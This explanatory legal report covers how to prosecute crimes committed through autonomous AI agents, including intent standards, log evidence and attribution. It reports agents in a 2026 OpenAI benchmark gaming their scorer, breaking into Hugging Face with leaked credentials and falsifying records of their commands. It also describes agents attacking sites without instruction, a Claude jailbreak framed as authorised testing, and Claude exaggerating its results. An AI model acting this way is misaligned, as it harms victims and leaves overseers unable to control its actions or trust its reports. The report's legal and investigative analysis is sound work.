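# Attributing and prosecuting crimes carried out through autonomous software agents

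## Agents, operators, developers and the law that applies to them

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out many steps with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write code, search records and answer customers. During 2026 agents also broke into other people's computers, sometimes because a criminal had told them to and sometimes without anyone asking for it. To prosecute such a case, investigators must trace the software's actions to the people behind it, establish what each of them knew and intended, and find a court that can try them.

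Prosecutors have some experience with crimes carried out through software, from pursuing the people behind botnets (networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely), exploits of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that move assets automatically) and crypto mixers (services that pool many users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom). That older software followed steps that a human had set in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so it can do harm that no human chose, which causes most of the difficulty for criminal law.

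### The agent and the people around it

Lawyers who write about agents define them similarly. *When AI goes rogue*, a question-and-answer piece on liability in the Independent Tribune, defines them as systems that make decisions and perform tasks independently, "without requiring significant human oversight". *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, emphasises planning, describing an agent as a system that plans an action of several steps and then executes it.

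Someone who writes a script to try a thousand passwords on a login page chooses the page, the passwords and their order. The script runs the same way each time, and anyone who reads it can see what it is for. Suppose the same person instead asks an agent to find out what a company charges its largest customers. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) proposes a step, perhaps a search of the company's website. Software around the model carries out the step and feeds the result back, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer or reaches a limit. Nobody wrote these steps in advance. If the price list is behind a login, the agent may report that and stop, or it may start trying passwords.

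The agent may also act differently from one day to the next, because models often respond differently to identical inputs, as Just Security notes. They also sometimes show abilities that surprise their developers. This weakens a familiar kind of evidence for prosecutors, since the sentence about prices proves much less about its writer's intent than the password script does.

The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its goal. The developer made the agent, its model or the software it runs on. The host is the company on whose servers or through whose accounts the agent runs, such as a cloud provider. The meanings of these terms vary in the legal literature, especially that of "operator". In Just Security, it means a company that builds a model and also offers it to the public through its own interface, while the person typing the instructions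 is the "user".

In June 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a novice who breached 14 companies with the help of two commercial coding agents. The novice was the operator. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, were the developers, and also the hosts to the extent that the models ran on their servers. Each party has different information relevant to the case. The operator knows what the job was for, the developer may know from testing how the model tends to behave, and the host has the account records.

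### The act and the state of mind

To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove both a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). A few strict-liability offences require only the act. American lawyers usually sort guilty states of mind into the four grades of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have followed in part. One break-in can illustrate all four grades. An agent working for a data broker gets past a hospital's login and copies patient records.

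- Purpose: the broker wanted the records and sent the agent to break in and get them.
- Knowledge: the broker wanted only a staff directory, but was practically certain that the agent would break through the login to reach it.
- Recklessness: the broker had watched this agent guess passwords on an earlier job, saw that it might do so again, and ran it on the hospital's site without restrictions.
- Negligence: the broker never thought about the risk, though a careful person in that trade would have.

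The mental state a prosecutor must prove depends on the offence. According to Just Security, most ordinary federal crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if unaware of the law. Some regulatory offences, such as those in export control, also require an intent to do what the law forbids. Courts treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one believes is probably true, as knowledge. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes knowing or intentional access, so the negligent broker faces little risk under it and the reckless one has a respectable defence.

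Elsewhere in criminal law, conscious risk-taking can be enough for a very serious conviction. A California jury found Marjorie Knoller guilty of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. People had warned her repeatedly, and the dogs had lunged at or bitten others in some 30 incidents, but she kept walking them unmuzzled although she admitted that she could not hold them. The prosecution did not have to prove that she wanted the neighbour dead. After a dispute over how much awareness murder requires, the California Supreme Court held in 2007 that she only had to be aware of endangering someone's life. Security lawyers draw similar comparisons about agents. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, whom Tucker interviewed for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), hesitantly likened the developers'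 position to that of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suits homicide or a civil suit but fits the CFAA badly, because proving that a company took a foolish risk does not prove that anyone there knowingly entered someone else's computer.

### Why the defendant has to be a person

The agent itself cannot stand trial. Federal criminal statutes apply to "whoever" does the forbidden thing, and the Dictionary Act, which defines common words in federal statutes, extends "whoever" to individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not to software. Convicting an agent would also achieve little, since a program has no money to pay a fine and prison means nothing for something that an operator can copy or delete. Corporations are not human either, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of one as early as 1909, but a corporation acts through employees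 and has money to lose. Congress could pass a statute allowing agents to be prosecuted, but it has not done so, and suitable punishments would still have to be devised.

The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm described the resulting gap to a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026. He suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents that summer. The reports would then read like an indictment that contained "the defendant's own confession of guilt", as quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The one thing missing from the real reports is a human being who meant to commit the acts.

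Prosecutors look for a person who acted through the software, and the law has long had rules for people who act through others. Under 18 U.S.C. 2, someone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as a principal, as if they had committed the offence directly. In the textbook case, an adult who sends a small child to take a purse is guilty of the theft, though the child is innocent. The rule clearly covers an operator who orders an agent to carry out a break-in.

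An accomplice helps someone else commit a crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an affirmative act that furthers the offence and an intent to facilitate it. A developer who removes an agent's safeguards so that a customer can defraud people would be an accomplice. Selling the same general-purpose coding agent to everyone would not be enough, even if the developer thinks it likely that some buyers are criminals.

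Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime, and an intent that the crime happen. A fraudster who works only with a software agent is therefore not a conspirator, though two fraudsters who share an agent are.

Accomplice liability also requires a crime to assist. If an agent breaks into a computer and no human had the state of mind that the offence requires, then in law nobody has committed that offence, and the developer cannot have aided it. Prosecutors must instead show that some human was a principal.

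### Three kinds of case

In an instructed crime, the operator orders the offence. The novice with the coding agents is one example. Another is the larger campaign described in Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), in which a hacker allegedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites at a cost that researchers put at about $5,000. The law here is old and clear, and the hard part is finding the operator. Just Security compares the AI to a human accomplice, whose help does not reduce the principal's guilt. Vague prompts should not matter either, because an operator who tells an agent to get into a company's systems has the necessary intent for the unauthorised entry, whatever method the agent uses.

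An uninstructed crime is something an agent does that no human asked for and that would be an offence if a person did it. It can happen in the middle of a lawful job. In May 2026, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot relayed in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), an OpenAI agent with a simple data-retrieval task tried to break into a government website, and researchers and officials knew of several similar attempts on government and university sites. In such cases, the operator's liability depends on what they expected the agent to do. A customer who has never seen an agent do this has probably committed no crime, but one who has seen it twice and uses the agent again with the same freedom is close to being reckless. The developer may have seen it many more times than any customer, but did not assign the task.

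An uninstructed crime can also happen during the developer's own testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tucker lists the disclosures that followed: Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a similar intrusion, and Google reported one as well. In these cases the developer is also the operator, and often the host. Attribution is easy, since the company has come forward. The obstacle is proving the mental state, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among engineers, evaluators and managers, none of whom may have known enough to be guilty alone. By 3 August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) were asking in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when its agent is the intruder.

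### Where enforcement stood in December 2026

Before those disclosures, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise 18 U.S.C. 1028 (identity fraud), 18 U.S.C. 1030 (the CFAA) and 18 U.S.C. 1343 (wire fraud), along with any other applicable federal criminal law. It targets "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" and anyone who uses AI during such access to further another crime. It expressly covers people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

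The order creates no new offence. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes section 4 as a way to direct resources towards violations of existing statutes, and the law firm Alston & Bird reads it the same way. Its wording also fits crimes that someone told an agent to commit far better than crimes an agent committed without being told to. A person who "utilizes" AI to get into a computer illegally has a purpose, but it is not obvious that a company has one when its test agent acts outside its instructions.

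People who use AI as a tool for crime do face charges. In November 2026 prosecutors indicted three people who had allegedly used it to impersonate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, according to the Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). But as of early December 2026, no criminal charge over a crime that an AI agent committed without instruction appears to have become public in any country, though a sealed indictment or a little-reported foreign case could exist. Mills, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), wrote on 13 October that nobody had filed charges over OpenAI's intrusions, and the legal actions that came to light afterwards were investigations and civil suits.

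The FBI director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised only to investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks criminal law. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do. That argument gets stronger with every disclosure, but it shows only that the company knew of a general tendency. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors are expected to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made that particular access unauthorised.

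Civil claimants have an easier path than prosecutors. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face intrusion; OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit relies on a California provision, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Such a rule helps prosecutors little, because they must still prove a guilty mind. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware's justice department subpoenaed the company. California's attorney general filed a civil suit on 16 November, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleging that the attack was foreseeable.

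A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the bill, describes a recklessness test for operators. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, two levels below the knowledge that prosecutors must prove today.

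## Reconstructing what the agent did

A break-in investigation usually begins with the victim's logs, which show that something got in and what it took. The operator, the developer or the host has the records that explain the break-in, and some of those records will be gone within weeks. An investigator therefore has to find out quickly who has each record and stop them from deleting it.

### The records and who holds them

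An agent often leaves more evidence than a human intruder, because the software around the model has to record each step to feed the result back to the model.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (what the operator typed) | Operator, and the developer or host if the model runs on its servers | What the operator asked for, and when |
| System instructions (standing orders placed ahead of the prompt) | Whoever set up the agent | What limits the agent had |
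| Tool calls (the agent's commands and their results) | Operator or host | What the agent did, step by step |
| Reasoning text (what the model wrote before acting) | Developer; customers often get only a summary | Whether the idea came from the prompt or arose during the run |
| Messages between agents | Whichever service carried them | Whether one agent acted at another's request |
| Host account logs | Host | Which account, payment method and internet address were behind the run |
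| Victim logs | Victim | What reached the victim's systems and what left them |
| Alerts, tickets and staff messages | Operator and developer | What people knew, and when |

If a data broker's agent copied a hospital's patient records, the hospital's logs might show a login at two in the morning, a large download and an address belonging to a cloud provider. The agent's tool calls might show that it guessed several passwords first. From this evidence alone, a jury could not tell whether the broker wanted the files. The prompt may show that. If the broker asked only for a staff directory, the prosecutor needs the alerts and emails that show what the broker had seen the agent do before.

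Where the records are depends on where the agent ran. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an incident write-up reposted online, describes attackers who installed both agents on a hijacked server and operated them remotely. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the attackers' working directory, which contained full session logs, including the attackers' prompts and the models' reasoning. If the attackers had deleted the directory first, the agents' developers would probably have had the only copies of the prompts.

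### Preserving records and getting permission to read them

The quickest legal tool in the United States is a preservation request. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a provider of communication or remote computing services must preserve the records it has when a government agency asks, even without a judge's approval. The duty lasts 90 days, and a renewed request extends it by another 90. If an agency had written to a host on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it would have had until 14 October to return with a court order, or until 12 January 2027 with a renewal.

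A preservation request covers only records that exist when it arrives, so it cannot recover deleted logs or require the provider to record anything new. The agency needs further legal process to obtain what the provider has saved. A subpoena is enough for names, payment details and session times. Most other account records require a court order under section 2703(d), which must rest on specific facts showing that the records are relevant. Content requires a search warrant, and so probable cause. The statute still allows access to some older content without a warrant, but the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires one for stored email.

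Prompts are easy to classify as content, since a person types them to a service much as they would an email. Tool calls and reasoning text are harder to classify, because no person wrote them and courts have said little about them. A careful investigator would get a warrant for everything, since a court could exclude the evidence at trial if the investigator misclassified it.

The Stored Communications Act is poorly suited to cases where the developer was running the agent itself, because it mainly protects customers' communications and a company's internal test has no customer. Prosecutors would use an ordinary search warrant or a grand jury subpoena, which a corporation cannot refuse by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1519.

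### The Hugging Face intrusion

Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion required nearly every kind of record in the table. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A few used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent had instructions to attack its target program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited that way, and agents assigned those targets began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

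Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in shared storage. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. The next day agents extracted files from Hugging Face, then ran their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. Many of the runs stopped early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

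According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents ran code on 41 data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected to security benchmarks.

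Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 logged events and a report to law enforcement, but its staff could not yet identify the model or say whose agents were involved. For the later timeline, the staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a staging post. They matched these to Hugging Face's platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

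OpenAI's staff discovered the intrusion separately. A monitoring alert on 19 July led them to files that the agents had left in a third party's storage account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already identified two of those credentials as stolen and replaced them. Its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone was also consistent with a thief who had first broken into OpenAI. Combined with the matching credentials and OpenAI's records of its own test runs, it linked the intrusion to the company, which disclosed its part on 21 July.

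### What the outside investigators could and could not see

The victim's logs and the agents' reasoning suggested somewhat different motives. Hugging Face's staff inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning text, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. The two motives overlapped, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to. The difference hardly matters legally, because neither motive gave the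 agents permission to enter. The reasoning text is more useful as evidence that the plan arose among the agents and did not come from their instructions.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and they spoke to nine of its researchers. The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts are missing small pieces, and none came with times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

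They did not examine what happened after 13 July, including the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. A prosecutor would care most about the safeguards and the investigation, because any criminal case would have to be against people or the company.

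### Authentication and hearsay

A party that offers a log in a US federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate computer output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) allow a qualified person to certify the output, or a copy of the data, in writing instead of testifying. An examiner usually certifies a copy by comparing its hash value with the original's. A hash value is a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

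A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the examiner copied it, but not that the entries were true in the first place. In the OpenAI case, some were false. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the reasoning text indicated that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But they could not rule out subtler cases, and a defence lawyer would emphasise that. The best answer is a second record that the agent could not alter. If the transcript shows a download and the victim's server logged a transfer of the same file, it is hard to argue that the entry is fake.

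The hearsay rule is a limited obstacle to using an agent's output as evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts, and Rule 801 covers only statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay because no person had made the assertion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, expects the same treatment for AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

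Human statements in the same file still need their own basis for admission as evidence. The data broker's prompt is admissible against the broker because it is the defendant's own statement. An engineer's ticket about an alarming test run is generally admissible against the company, as an employee's statement about their job, but not automatically against a manager who is personally on trial.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

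Someone, usually an expert, must explain these records to the jury. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

Experts now depend on AI to reconstruct what an agent did, and it can mislead them. Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial models on the attack logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so they ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own machines. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they did not catch for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They say they cannot rule out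 that it misled them.

An expert who only repeated such an analysis would have trouble getting the testimony admitted under Rule 702. It would be safer to use the model as a search tool and have a human examiner check the entries that matter against the raw logs. Prosecutors do not need all 17,600 actions to prove unauthorised access, and a witness can explain a dozen of them properly. Rule 1006 also allows a summary of records too large to examine in court, if the other side can inspect the originals.

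Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies. For example, the prosecution might offer a program's conclusions through a technician who only ran it. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability test to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side.

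Under that wording, the draft rule would not cover most agent logs. A log entry that shows a program copying a file records an event, like an entry in a phone bill. A timeline containing an AI model's inference that the agent acted on its own initiative includes an opinion, and the rule would cover that opinion if no expert vouched for it.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is a long way from taking effect. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to move forward for now. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to examine whether it needs the rule at all, and by early November officials were slowly moving toward shelving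 the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Lawyers can still use the draft's explanatory note as a list of questions for a Rule 702 hearing, such as what records a system deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

### Running the agent again

A defence lawyer may well demand that the prosecution run the agent again in front of an expert. The second run would often go differently, since models vary in their answers to identical inputs and a small difference early on can change what the agent does later. The websites, passwords and other agents it encountered will have changed as well. In the OpenAI case, nobody outside the company could rerun the agent, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers no longer had access to the research model.

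A failed rerun does not show that the log is wrong, because the log records what happened on one occasion. Reruns are useful for estimating how often an agent would do the same thing again. Suppose an expert gives the data broker's prompt to the same agent 100 times and it breaks into the test site in 60 of them. The logs still have to prove that the agent broke into the hospital, but the result shows how large the risk was, and it would count heavily against a broker who had seen similar results beforehand. The experiment needs the same model version, instructions and tools. Developers regularly retire models, so investigators should ask for the model version to be preserved along with the logs.

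### What the reasoning text is worth

One of the OpenAI agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This suggests that its instructions did not ask for the attack and were clear enough for the model to restate their limits. The sentence is not legally a confession, because the agent is not a defendant and no employee wrote it, but a jury could easily take it as one.

It is less certain that such text reveals why an agent acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old now and the test was artificial, but the results are enough reason for a court not to treat reasoning text as a transparent record of why an agent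 acted.

The reasoning text from the July intrusion deserves somewhat more trust, because the agents' behaviour fits it. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the benchmark's targets, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack once others found no connection. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. A prosecutor would still need the original wording, because many passages in the published report are paraphrases.

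### How evidence gets lost

Routine deletion probably destroys the most evidence. Hosts clear logs on a schedule, and an agent may work through temporary machines that vanish within hours. Responding to an attack can also destroy evidence, because people naturally wipe and rebuild the affected systems. After agents compromised its internal storage system in an earlier episode, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July. It told Wijk and colleagues that this had erased the messages on the earlier board. According to OpenAI's own report, it had preserved the old system's storage the day before. Both statements can be true if an offline copy of the messages survives, and a subpoena could establish whether one does.

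Investigators also lose evidence when someone keeps a summary and discards the original. A summary of a run may record that the agent "accessed a dataset" but omit the failed logins that show it had been denied access. If an AI model wrote the summary, the expert may not be able to explain the omission. If a party loses or destroys the originals in bad faith, Rule 1004 bars it from proving their contents by other means.

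The hardest problem arises when the company under suspicion controls the evidence. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted how much the victim had published with how little OpenAI had. OpenAI later cooperated considerably, and the outside investigators took no payment from it. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. On their first visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Further visits and a much larger set of transcripts led them to revise the report substantially.

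A criminal investigation would have powers that they lacked, though it could run into claims of legal privilege. OpenAI's lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist them, and companies often argue that such work is confidential preparation for litigation. Courts sometimes reject this argument, as in 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach.

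The underlying facts are not privileged, and some of the most important are about what people did. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the storage system to exchange messages and reach other machines. According to OpenAI's report, the on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

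## Linking the agent to a person

Unlike OpenAI, which came forward after the Hugging Face intrusion, criminals who use agents do not identify themselves, so investigators have to trace the run back to a person. Even a complete record of the agent's tool calls may not help, because it shows what the agent did, not who started it.

### From network address to human being

The hospital in the earlier example has one lead, an IP address belonging to a cloud provider. The provider can look up which customer was using that address at two in the morning. The customer's account lists a name, possibly false, and a payment method, which is harder to fake because a bank or exchange has usually checked someone's identity papers. The account's login history may lead to a home internet connection, and a search of the home may turn up a laptop. The prosecution then has to show who was using the laptop.

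| Link | What connects it to the next one | How the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The provider's record of who had the address at that time | The traffic came through a VPN (a service that hides the user's own address) or a hijacked machine |
| Host account | Sign-up details and login history | Someone stole the account or opened it in a false name |
| Payment | The bank's or exchange's customer records | The card was stolen, or the money passed through a mixer |
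| Device | Saved passwords, files and session logs | Several people used it, or someone controlled it remotely |
| Person | Messages, witnesses, other accounts open on the device | Someone else was at the keyboard |

In October 2013, FBI officers arrested Ross Ulbricht in a San Francisco public library and seized his laptop while he was still logged in as the administrator of Silk Road, a darknet drug market. This linked him to the account within seconds. Investigators rarely catch a suspect logged in, and most have to infer who was using the device from everything else on it.

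Investigators do not need trial-quality evidence for early steps such as a search warrant, which requires only probable cause. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* cites a federal appeals court that has never required a warrant affidavit to meet the standard for expert testimony. A tracing method too unreliable to use at trial can therefore still lead investigators to a laptop with much better evidence on it.

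### Where the chain breaks

Stolen credentials break the link between an account and the person using it. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes a lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties using other people's API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service. The records of those requests lead first to the keys' owners, themselves victims. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, whose agents did nearly all the work, ended one breach by dumping more than 2,100 cloud access tokens from over 40 companies. Anyone with a working token can act under its owner's name. In the captured-logs case, attackers had installed Claude and Codex on a hijacked server, so the network address also belonged to a victim.

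Resold access puts a middleman between the user and the model. In a September 2026 threat report covered by Otto, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of silently passing customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. One forwarded request contained surveillance footage of a tracked person, and Anthropic thought the user probably had ties to the People's Liberation Army. In such a case, a subpoena to Anthropic would produce, at best, an account opened on the middleman's behalf. The customer's name would be in the middleman's records in China, where an American subpoena has no force.

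When a suspect runs an open-weight model on their own machine, neither a hosting company nor the model's developer has a record of the prompts. Investigators have only the victim's logs, any servers or accounts the agent used, and the machine itself. The machine may contain the whole session, but the suspect can wipe it.

Agents also weaken some of the clues analysts use to guess who is behind an attack. Analysts used to treat skill as a sign that a state was involved, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable because a hacktivist, a loose group of criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Working hours can suggest a time zone, but agents can work around the clock, as Claude did when the two Chinese undergraduates in the same report used it to search for software flaws.

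### What a host can see

Even when the model runs on the developer's own servers, the records may describe the crime in detail without identifying anyone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is the best-known example. In mid-September 2025 the company's staff noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. Over about ten days they mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The attackers had targeted around 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number. They had told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests, and had split the job into tasks that looked harmless individually.

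Anthropic also estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from scanning networks and writing attack code to sorting the stolen data. The humans stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Those approvals would be strong evidence of intent against whoever typed them. Investigators would need to check the rest of the transcript against the victims' logs, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and reported credentials that did not work.

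Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was responsible. It named no individual and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outsiders could use to check the conclusion. Security researchers criticised it for leaving out the indicators.

A conclusion of this kind is an intelligence attribution. Analysts compare tools, targets and infrastructure with earlier campaigns and state how confident they are that the same group is at work. That is enough to ban accounts, warn victims or impose sanctions, but even a correct attribution does not identify a defendant, because a group may have hundreds of members and a prosecutor has to prove what one of them did. The September 2026 report contains a similar case, in which an attacker with the handle "JackPoterz" behaved like Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state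 hacking group, but the handle and the resemblance would not support a charge against anyone.

Prosecutors sometimes identify individual members of a hacking group. In July 2018 the special counsel Robert Mueller indicted 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, by name and unit, for hacking the Democratic Party. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so no jury has tested that evidence. A trial would also be difficult because the best evidence of who carried out an attack is often secret, and defendants have the right to challenge the evidence against them.

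### How investigators identified the man behind Bitcoin Fog

The most detailed public example of identifying one person behind a piece of software is the case of Bitcoin Fog, a crypto mixer that opened on 27 October 2011 and charged a fee of 2 to 2.5% of each deposit. In April 2021, officers arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport. By then, more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $336 million at the time of the transactions, had gone through the mixer.

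Whoever launched the mixer had taken precautions. The announcement came from a user called Akemashite Omedetou, Japanese for "Happy New Year", whose email account had a fake name and whose owner reached it through a VPN. Beckett (2021), in *Statement of Facts*, the affidavit of an Internal Revenue Service investigator, sets out how the government got past them. The same email address appeared on the account that had paid for the web address bitcoinfog.com, and the money for that payment had taken a strange route:

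1. On 29 September 2011 Sterlingov opened an account in his own name at Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange in Japan. He paid in 100 euros a few days later.
2. On 19 October this account sent 36 bitcoin to an address outside the exchange, and from there they went to a second Mt. Gox account under a different email address.
3. On 20 October the second account sent 35 bitcoin to a third, which sent $80 to a payment service called Aurum Xchange. From there $76 went to an account at Liberty Reserve, a digital currency service in Costa Rica.
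4. On 25 October the Liberty Reserve account paid for the web address.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On 24 November 2011, someone using one network address logged in to the second and third Mt. Gox accounts, the Liberty Reserve account that had paid for the web address, and another Liberty Reserve account in Sterlingov's real name. That last account listed his home address in Gothenburg and a Swedish phone number registered to him. The phone number was also attached to a Google account, where investigators with a warrant found a note in Russian titled "Putting Money" and dated 29 September 2011. The note described how to move funds through a series of services, in steps that matched the route of the payment.

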